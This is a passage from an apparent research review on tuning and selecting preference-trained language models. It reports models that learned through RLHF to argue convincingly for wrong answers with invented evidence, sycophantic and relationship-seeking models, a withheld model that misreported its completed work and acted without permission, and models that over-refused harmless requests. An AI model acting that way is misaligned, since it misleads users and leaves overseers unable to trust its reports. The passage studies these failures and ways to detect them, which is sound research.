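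| Supervised model, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised model, 10,000 examples (the starting point) | 36.7% | 44.3% |

The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 across all the models tested, and 0.94 across only those the researchers had trained themselves. Both correlations are high, but the models ranged from an untuned one that won 6.5% of human comparisons to GPT-4, which won 69.8%, so they were easier to rank than similar runs in a sweep. The rankings disagreed on the order of two pairs in the table. People preferred PPO to ChatGPT, and the model trained on the smaller supervised dataset to the one trained on the larger, though both gaps in the human results were small enough to be chance.

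Dubois and colleagues then increased the number of PPO steps and the n in best-of-n. With human feedback, the win rate rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The noisy pool of simulated raters reproduced this pattern. Win rates from a single GPT-4 prompt showed no overoptimization, and that prompt rated best-of-1,024 far above PPO, contrary to the human results. Yet it agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did, so a judge's agreement with people on individual pairs didn't indicate whether its win rates would show the decline.

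The researchers attribute this to inconsistent verdicts, which produce a worse reward model that PPO then exploits. By their measure, variability was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy pool and 0.10 for the GPT-4 prompt. But GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and judged the results in that experiment, so it may also have shared the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues did see win rates fall when GPT-4 judged models trained with direct preference methods.

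Another test came close to measuring whether people agree with a selection made by proxy. With simulated raters, the best PPO model trained on the noisy pool's verdicts scored ten points above the starting model. Human raters saw no improvement. The PPO model won 43% of their comparisons, and the starting model won 44%. This was an unusually harsh case because the pool included deliberately reversed labels. With human raters, PPO reached 50% when trained on the GPT-4 prompt's verdicts and 55% when trained on human verdicts.

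Both the crowdworkers and the simulated raters in this study tended to prefer longer answers, and average length rose from 278 characters in the starting model to 570 with best-of-16. The researchers took the range of settings for the human-feedback runs from the simulation, so people never rated models with settings outside that range.

### Wrong answers that people approve

People can reject a garbled summary at a glance, but they are less reliable when an answer takes effort to check. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely because labelers in an earlier OpenAI project had approved summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor.

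Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this problem on tasks with known answers. They used PPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of such arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

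Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after PPO. In all three experiments, raters approved of the models' outputs more often after PPO, even though accuracy barely improved.

| Experiment | Change in approval (points) | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs approved |
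| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it isolates how convincing the errors were. The raters were no less careful with the tuned model. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The tuned model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the raters wrote. In one example, the tuned model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but the earlier model's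 mistake was easier to find.

A developer who used these human ratings to choose between the two programming models would have picked the tuned one, which led by more than three standard errors. More raters of the same kind wouldn't have helped. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how typical this result is. They examined the code for the story questions and found that it cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 each, so 86% to 88% of the questions no longer had enough text to settle the answer. The reward models did not see the stories at all. The model therefore had little way to learn to answer correctly, though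 it could still learn to sound correct.

Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO. When they left text out again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two experiments, though they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also lost text.

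The original researchers replied that limited information is realistic, because human raters often can't check a long document either. That is true of some rating work, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should lack the story too. The critique therefore weakens the claim that ordinary preference tuning produces misleading models. It bears less on the human ratings, which Chandna and colleagues did not repeat. Raters with limited time approved more wrong answers once a model had learned to argue persuasively for them, whatever had caused it to learn this.

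### Models that people like in short conversations

The largest human study here compared tuned models in open conversation, where there is usually no correct answer to check. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back participants from PRISM, a 2023 project in which 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbot answers. Of these, 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which:

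- the base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already preference-tuned
- a pooled model, made by training the base model with DPO on all participants' ratings from 2023
- a personalized model, trained in a similar way but with ten extra learned tokens for each participant
- a prompted model, an untrained 8- or 70-billion-parameter Llama that received a description of the participant

Participants held four rounds of conversation, one each on any subject, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed one opening message, saw all four replies and chose a favourite. They then talked to every model for at least two minutes in total before ranking and rating them. The study produced 8,473 conversations.

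| Measure | Personalized | Pooled | Base | Prompted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen as best opening reply | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Rating after the conversation, relative to base (100-point scale) | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Hypothetical weekly payment, relative to base | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

People preferred both fine-tuned models to the base model on all three measures. The advantage extended to emotional wellbeing, which the training data did not cover. Personalization added little to the gain from pooled ratings.

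Part of the advantage came from longer replies. The fine-tuned models' opening replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. If that relationship were causal, the 49 extra characters would raise the odds by about 25%, which is most of the pooled model's 31% advantage. The personalized model kept a significant lead after the researchers adjusted for length.

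GPT-5.4 graded the replies from 1 to 10 on four traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two models on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking and 0.46 higher on specificity. Relationship-seeking here means acting as a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. The fine-tuned models were also slightly less willing to take a clear position.

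People's ratings rose with each of the three increased traits. With length and the other traits held constant, one extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, one of sycophancy with 2.3 points and one of relationship-seeking with 1.1. Multiplying these figures by how much each trait increased in the models gives rough contributions of about 2.2 rating points from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking. These are correlations, so they can't prove that people liked the flattery itself, but participants did not dislike it enough to reject the models.

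### Where simulated users departed from real ones

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o using each participant's profile to play that person. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the real participant's transcripts. In another, it held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those.

GPT-4o's average rankings were close to the human ones, with correlations of 0.99 for the transcripts and 0.98 for the simulated conversations. However, each correlation covered only four models. GPT-4o also ranked the pooled model above the personalized one when it used the transcripts. It picked the individual's favourite 40% of the time from the transcripts and 32% from the simulated conversations, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on their favourite 69% of the time.

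Order affected the simulated users much more than it affected people. In their own conversations, the simulated users ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%, compared with 24.1% and 28.6% for people.

Randomizing the order, as the researchers did, evens out order bias but doesn't correct a preference that people and judges share. Simulated and real users rewarded length, sycophancy and specificity to a similar degree, though simulated users valued relationship-seeking less. Replacing the judge with human raters would therefore have done little to stop a sweep from selecting a more flattering model.

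Simulated users also behaved differently from people in conversation. They chose generic policy debates rather than subjects such as abortion or immigration, wrote in polished prose, and flattered the models more than people did (3.4 against 1.2 on the 10-point scale). In human conversations, when either side was more sycophantic, the other tended to become more sycophantic in the next turn. With simulated users, a more sycophantic user message led to a less sycophantic reply. A developer who tested only on simulated conversations could miss flattery that builds over several turns with a real person.

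### Regret, and the price of asking people

A developer needs to distinguish three outcomes, because each calls for a different check. People may reject an answer as soon as they read it, as Stiennon and colleagues' labelers did. They may approve it because they miss its errors, as Wen and colleagues' raters did. Or they may like it at first and regret it later, which a rating at the end of the conversation can't detect.

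None of these four studies measured regret. PRISM-X participants gave their ratings within a session that lasted 52 minutes on average, and nobody asked them weeks later whether a flattering reply had led them to a bad decision. Kirk and colleagues cite other research in which sycophancy made people behave less considerately and repeated contact with relationship-seeking AI led to emotional attachment. These findings are a reason to worry about the traits people rewarded, but they don't show that these participants came to regret their choices.

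There is little human evidence about choosing settings. Only two studies, Stiennon et al. and Dubois et al., had people rate models at several strengths of optimization. They varied β, the number of steps or n, but didn't test a full grid of settings. Wen et al. compared models before and after tuning. PRISM-X compared four kinds of model, so it can't show whether a larger β would have kept the specificity and reduced the flattery.

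Cost explains only some of this gap. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one model on 805 instructions, so rating all 27 models in a sweep would have cost about $6,500. Careful checking is much more expensive. At ten minutes per program, judging 250 programs from each of 27 models would take more than 1,100 hours. Even with ten minutes per program, the programming raters still approved nearly half of the tuned model's wrong programs.

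## Deployed and publicly ranked models chosen on scores

In April 2025, two companies had problems with models that had done well on their chosen scores. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users, and Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena score that belonged to a different version of Llama 4 from the one it released. Neither company published a comparison in which one setting changed and the rest stayed fixed, so these are case reports, which provide weaker evidence about causes than a controlled sweep but involve real models and users.

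### The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest account of the ChatGPT episode. In the year after launching GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff typically tested many small training changes separately, combined them into a single model and evaluated the result. The training included reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users.

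The April changes concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that each pass a test alone can fail it when combined, even if their effects just add up. Suppose a flattering answer earns 0.5 points less reward than a plain one, and each of three changes raises its relative reward by 0.2. Any one change leaves the flattering answer 0.3 points behind, but all three put it 0.1 ahead. If half of the reference model's answers are flattering and β is 0.1, the exact solution to the standard objective gives flattering answers 0.7% of the time before the changes, 4.7% after any one of them and 73% after all three.

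*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a selection process that resembled a sweep. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

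Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users. The company launched the update because the other evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

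OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What the update can show about tuning

OpenAI named changes to reward signals and their weights. It did not mention β or the learning rate, so the case is not evidence that a weak KL penalty or an aggressive learning rate caused the flattery. In the standard objective, though, doubling one signal's weight increases that signal's influence as much as halving β would, without changing the weights of the other signals.

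Lambert infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this model was too easy to over-optimize. Such a model would have learned from single rated answers instead of pairs. Lambert's inference seems plausible, but OpenAI published no plots of reward against quality that could confirm it.

The system message that the update launched with may also have contributed to the sycophancy. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, said it had "unintended behavior effects". The April changes can't explain all of the sycophancy, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and chief executive Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault.

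The case is stronger evidence about selection. Users' thumbs ratings were part of the new reward and were also measured in the A/B tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Any tendency of users to reward agreement would have raised the model's score in both training and testing. The feedback came from live users, so the problem was not a language-model judge misjudging what people would approve of.

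The case also does not show that most people would have rejected the model. Users in the A/B test liked it, and the complaints came from those Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users. Some people stayed attached to GPT-4o long afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported that users protested when OpenAI announced the model's retirement in early 2026, partly because they found the newer model cold. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, and they were using a different version from the one withdrawn in April 2025.

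In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users may return daily because the product is useful or because they have formed an unhealthy habit, so daily returns are not a reliable measure of that satisfaction. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though their difficulties may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but did not attribute these to the April update in particular.

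### Behaviour tests that can stop a release

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B tests are better evidence than the fixed set because the model could not have been fitted to those users' messages. But if the same grader produced the training reward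 and the test results, both would miss any flattery it failed to detect. The card's section on sycophancy sets no score above which OpenAI would hold a model back.

According to the online assessment *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), Anthropic has reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 on Petri, a set of automated behaviour tests. This result compares models and is not a rule for deciding which ones to release.

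Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

By September 2026, OpenAI required models to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use them widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents this requirement as part of the company's response to a security incident and to the model's hacking ability. Many of the card's alignment tests concern unauthorized actions and false reports of completed work. OpenAI built some of them after training ended, so the training could not have targeted them. The card also includes simulated conversations that test for emotional reliance, which is closer to the problem with GPT-4o.

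The same card reports scores corrected for answer length on HealthBench, a test of health advice. A model whose answers average 2,000 characters gets no adjustment. Models with longer answers lose 2.99 points per 500 extra characters, and those with shorter answers gain points at the same rate. GPT-5.5 had a raw score of 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, and GPT-6 Astra had 56.9 with answers averaging 1,760. After the correction, Astra led by 58.3 to 56.5.

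Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done and more inclined to go ahead without permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). OpenAI gave the results of behaviour tests more weight than gains in ability, which it had not done with GPT-4o. However, the reported failures were deception and overreach, so we can't tell from this case how much flattery would stop a release.

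### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena scores language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to its users' votes. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of comparisons between them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million comparisons and found that some companies tested many unreleased models on the site and published only the score of the one they preferred.

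"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google in a sample collected from January to March 2025. Including the Arena's separate vision leaderboard raised Meta's total to 43. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues explain that developers often finish with several candidates trained with different methods or settings, and that a clear lead on the Arena can decide which one they release. The Arena comparison is then the last step of a sweep, with human voters in place of a judge model.

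How much testing several variants raises the published score is disputed. The paper's simulation figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, their standard deviation would have to be about 65 points in the first case and about 27 in the second.

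LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates that the bias is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks towards zero as new users vote. It adds that helping companies find their best model is good.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as inflation. The highest-scoring variant leads partly because people prefer it and partly by luck, as the winner's curse predicts. Suppose 27 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 27 points, and each measured score has an independent error of 10 points. The winner would score about 58 points above the average variant, of which only about 7 would be luck. Fresh votes would remove only those 7 points. Whether the other 51 represent better answers depends on what voters reward.

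Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objects that the confidence intervals overlap. The gap is indeed only about one standard error, but a gap of that size can still move a model several places up the table. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about two standard errors, which is some evidence of a real difference.

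In another experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that a language model judges Arena-Hard, so this result does not show that human voters would have seen as large an improvement.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated privilege of a few companies, and want a limit of, for example, three variants at a time and a ban on withholding scores. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as the site can handle. It proposed a milder rule, which would mark a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. This would address lucky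 scores, but it would not stop a company from selecting the style that voters like best.

### The Llama 4 chat variant

When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". The Decoder (2025) reported that the downloadable Maverick was a different model, which the Arena had not yet tested. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider that tested 27 private variants before making public one that ranked second.

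In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" for human preference. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and promised to update its rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. LMArena's rules had not expressly forbidden customized models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and the entry's name included the word "Experimental".

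The Decoder describes the answers in the published comparisons as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In earlier data, Arena voters had favoured length, lists and bold text but not emojis, so the length and formatting are more likely to have helped than the emoticons. People cast these votes, so the high score was not an automated judge's error. The episode shows how a developer can benefit from choosing or tuning a model for quick human comparisons.

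LMArena's statement does not explain how Meta customized the model, so the case gives little evidence about which settings produce such a model. New preference data, a different reward, a longer run or a lower β could each have made the answers longer. A lower score for the downloadable Maverick would not measure the winner's curse either, because it would not be a retest of the same model.

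## Tests of other ways to choose the settings

Researchers have tested several alternatives to keeping the run with the highest score, mostly to train a better model and rarely to choose among finished ones. All of them still rely on some measure of quality.

### Fixing the distance instead of β

The same β can result in two models moving very different distances from their starting points. In the exact solution to the standard objective, only the ratio of reward to β matters, so if one reward model's scores are twice as spread out as another's, β must be twice as large to produce the same tuned model. A developer can avoid this problem by setting a target KL divergence and letting the program adjust β during training.

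Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI described such a controller in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). After each batch, the program calculates

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the model is at 9. The error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the model stays at 9 nats, β doubles in about 35 batches. When the divergence drops below the target, β falls. These adjustments add almost no computation, because the program estimates the KL divergence anyway. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, liken β in this role to a Lagrange multiplier, the weight that enforces a limit in a constrained optimization problem.

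Researchers still have to choose a target for the divergence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model for both helpfulness and safety. They tuned the KL penalty by hand to keep the divergence below 6, because above that the model refused harmless requests much more often.

The finished model refused 0% to 5.2% of harmless requests, depending on the test set and the sampling temperature. It complied with 0.4% to 18% of harmful ones, compared with 17% to 91% for the supervised model. A reward that favours safety might have kept rising as the model became overcautious, so the refusal test added information the reward lacked. But the researchers mention the overcaution in only one sentence and give no refusal rates above the limit.

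A divergence of 6 is unlikely to suit other projects. Stiennon and colleagues' final summarizers, which people liked, ended 14 to 18 nats from their starting point. In Moskovitz and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, a small, old language model, quality began to fall at a divergence below 2.

### Trying many values of β with one trained model

Finding a good β normally takes several training runs. Liu and colleagues developed decoding-time realignment, a method that imitates those runs with one tuned model and its reference model.

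In the exact solution, the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) is proportional to exp(r/β). Raising that ratio to the power λ gives exp(λr/β), which is what training at β/λ would have produced. The realigned model is therefore

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]^λ

The reward no longer appears, so the two models are all that is needed. Making these probabilities add up to one would require a sum over every possible answer, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the two models' logits, their raw scores for the next token:

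mixed logits = λ × (tuned model's logits) + (1 − λ) × (reference model's logits)

At λ = 0 the combined model is the reference model, and at λ = 1 it is the tuned one. Values between 0 and 1 approximate tuning with a stronger KL penalty, and values above 1 approximate a weaker one. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the reference model gives the first a 50% chance while a model tuned at β = 0.1 gives it 80%. Setting λ to 0.5 approximates β = 0.2 and gives the first token a 67% chance. Setting λ to 2 approximates β = 0.05 and raises the chance to 94%.

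To test this, the researchers trained a model to summarize Reddit posts at β = 0.1, used mixed models to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and retrained models at those values for comparison. Google's PaLM 2 acted as judge, comparing summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixed models' win rates were close to those of the retrained models, and both kinds of model scored better at a β below 0.1. They matched less closely on how often they gave the preferred summary in a stored pair the higher probability per token, and their results on this measure diverged once λ exceeded 1.

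Large values of λ can also damage the text. In a task that required rewriting arguments as prose, a model at λ = 5 copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent. The cause could be the extrapolation itself or the weak penalty it approximates.

Generating each answer with two models doubles the time and memory needed. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using the method to find promising values and retraining only with those. Averaging the two models' weights avoids the extra time and memory but gave worse results.

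The method reduces the compute needed for a sweep but doesn't make the score more valid, as one of the researchers' experiments illustrates. They rewarded a small model only for writing summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. As λ rose, the reward rose for both mixed and retrained models, but their win rate as judged by PaLM 2 fell. Ranking the models by reward would therefore have led to the wrong β.

A sweep that takes little compute is more useful when the developer has a second measure. Liu and colleagues applied the method to Zephyr, which Hugging Face had trained at β = 0.1, and found that a stronger penalty would hardly change its score on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 judges. They then retrained it at β = 0.2. The MT-Bench score fell from 7.37 to 7.23 out of 10, but accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 12.7% to 30.0%, much closer to the supervised model's 36.5%. Its score on a truthfulness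 test fell by 2.7 points. A developer choosing by MT-Bench alone would have kept β = 0.1 and missed the gain in mathematics.

### Scoring with a model that training did not use

PaLM 2's judgments revealed the failure of the length reward because the model had not been used in training. In any sweep, a developer can check for similar failures by ranking the runs with an unrelated judge or with a reward model trained on a separate part of the preference data. Either check helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the training reward.

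Splitting the data also leaves each reward model with fewer comparisons to learn from. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, avoided this by training each of five reward models on all the data. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples.

The researchers compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus half the variance. If one model gives an answer 3 points and the other four give it 0, the combined scores are 0.6, 0 and −0.12. Here the second and third rules remove the benefit of fooling a single model. If all five models have learned from the same data to give a flattering answer 2 points, all three rules give it 2.

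The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. The researchers also ran it with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimization with or without flipped labels, but averaging did when labels were flipped. Compared with a typical single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped ones.

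With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. A β of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce quality. With a single reward model, β had to be 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. An ensemble can therefore change which β is best, so a developer who adds one should tune β again.

This is encouraging, but the main PPO comparison used whichever β gave each method the best final gold score, a choice that a developer without a gold model could not have made. The experiment also used the ensemble as the training reward, so it doesn't show how well an ensemble would rank the finished models in a sweep. Fine-tuning and running several copies of a small reward model takes a modest amount of extra compute compared with training a larger one.

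Scorers trained on similar answers may also fail on the same answers. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, sorted the answers produced during reinforcement learning by whether they contained any token that would not have occurred at that point in the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs without such tokens but on 58.1% of pairs with them, not much better than chance. Answers with such tokens became more common as training went on.

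Dai and colleagues warn that every member of an ensemble may make the same errors on these unfamiliar answers. Their method lowers the estimated value of only the unfamiliar tokens during training. In a sweep, the share of unfamiliar answers could indicate when a reward score is no longer trustworthy, though they did not test this use.

### Limiting each reward to its useful range

Many developers add up several rewards, and each may stop tracking quality at a different point. Moskovitz and colleagues tried to find that point for each reward and train the model to reach but not exceed it.

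Researchers trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely its wording matched the line a person had written, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. Other automatic measures of the wording's quality and variety took the place of human ratings.

To locate the thresholds, the researchers ran PPO on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and measured quality during training. Quality rose and then fell as each reward increased. They fitted a smooth surface to quality as a function of both rewards and used the reward values at its highest point as the thresholds. These thresholds differed from the peaks found separately because the rewards were correlated, and they worked better in training.

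The most successful method kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while holding each reward at its threshold. It learned a weight for each reward, in essence by repeating the update

new weight = old weight + step size × (threshold − current reward)

The weight on a reward rises when the reward is too low and falls when it is too high. The weight can become negative, which pushes the reward back down. The KL controller works on the same principle but uses the divergence instead of the reward.

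This method ended with higher quality than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten trial runs to choose PPO's weights, the same number they had used to find the thresholds. It also held up better when they trained three times as long. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% made the results worse, so a developer would need to find them quite precisely.

Ten preliminary runs take a lot of compute for a large model, so the researchers also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run of twice the usual length, using a standard search method called Nelder-Mead. It performed well, although it sometimes settled on thresholds that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The researchers caution that only a small range of thresholds was feasible, so one of the initial guesses may already have been good.

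Here the same measure of quality set the thresholds and judged the results. If that measure had overrated some feature of the text, the constrained model would have been tuned to that feature too. A developer could use human ratings instead, but would need ratings at many stages of several runs, and would probably need new thresholds after retraining a reward model.

### Stopping when an outside score falls

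In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler rule for computing clusters that many customers share. The program evaluates each model at regular intervals with a score that training doesn't optimize. If the score falls k times in a row (normally two), the program ends the run and keeps the best checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues ran the tests on artificial training curves, generated for 200 jobs at a time, and trained no language models. In 60% of the reinforcement learning runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it kept rising apart from noise.

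With mostly reinforcement learning jobs, the rule stopped 99.3% of the failing runs and 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at 65% of its length caught all the failing runs but also cut short 64.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that watched for the training loss to level off caught only 38.3% of the failing runs. The results depended on how noisy the evaluation was:

| Standard deviation of the noise in each score | Failing runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
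| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 100% | 0% |
| 3 points | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 5 points | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 12 points | 69.6% | 14.0% |

A win rate on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 points, close to the value in the second row. Evaluating more often saved more computing. The program saved 24.1% of the planned total when it evaluated every 5% of a run, and 0.7% when it evaluated every 30%.

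Actual training curves may be harder to judge. A run may level off for a while, which the simulated healthy runs never did. If the true score is constant and the errors are independent, six evaluations will include two declines in a row about 52% of the time. Stopping a run that has finished improving does little harm, but the rule would also stop one that was about to improve again. Many of Rafailov and colleagues' DPO runs also peaked in the first quarter of training, so a program that evaluated every 15% of a run would have scored them only once before the peak.

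The rule also can't detect errors in the evaluation score. If a judge favours flattery and the model is becoming more flattering, the score keeps rising and the run continues.

### Warning signs inside the model

Some researchers look for signs of overoptimization in the model's internal activity. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add up the absolute values of the numbers entering the model's final layer and subtract the same sum for the numbers leaving it. They call the difference energy loss.

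Miao and colleagues tested this with reward models trained on human preferences for dialogue and summaries. Energy loss rose during PPO in every model they tested, and it rose most on answers that GPT-4 had labelled as exploiting the reward model. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, greater energy loss lowers the limit on how closely an answer can depend on its prompt. Energy loss should therefore work best for detecting generic answers, such as repetitive or overcautious ones. It might miss flattery, because a flattering answer can be tailored to what the user wrote.

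Miao and colleagues used energy loss as a penalty during training, not as a rule for stopping or choosing a checkpoint. With Llama 3 8B on general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained with an ordinary KL penalty in 51% of comparisons, preferred the KL-trained model in 20%, and judged the rest ties. Since GPT-4 both labelled the exploitative answers and judged the models, its biases could have affected both results.

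InfoRM, an earlier method from several of the same researchers, was also developed for preference rewards but monitors the reward model instead. It compresses each answer into a small set of numbers meant to keep only what matters for the preference, and treats answers as a warning sign when their numbers are far from those of the supervised model's answers. In the newer study, GPT-4 preferred the energy-loss model to one trained with InfoRM by 39% to 25%, and preferred a model trained with both methods to the InfoRM model by 44% to 22%.

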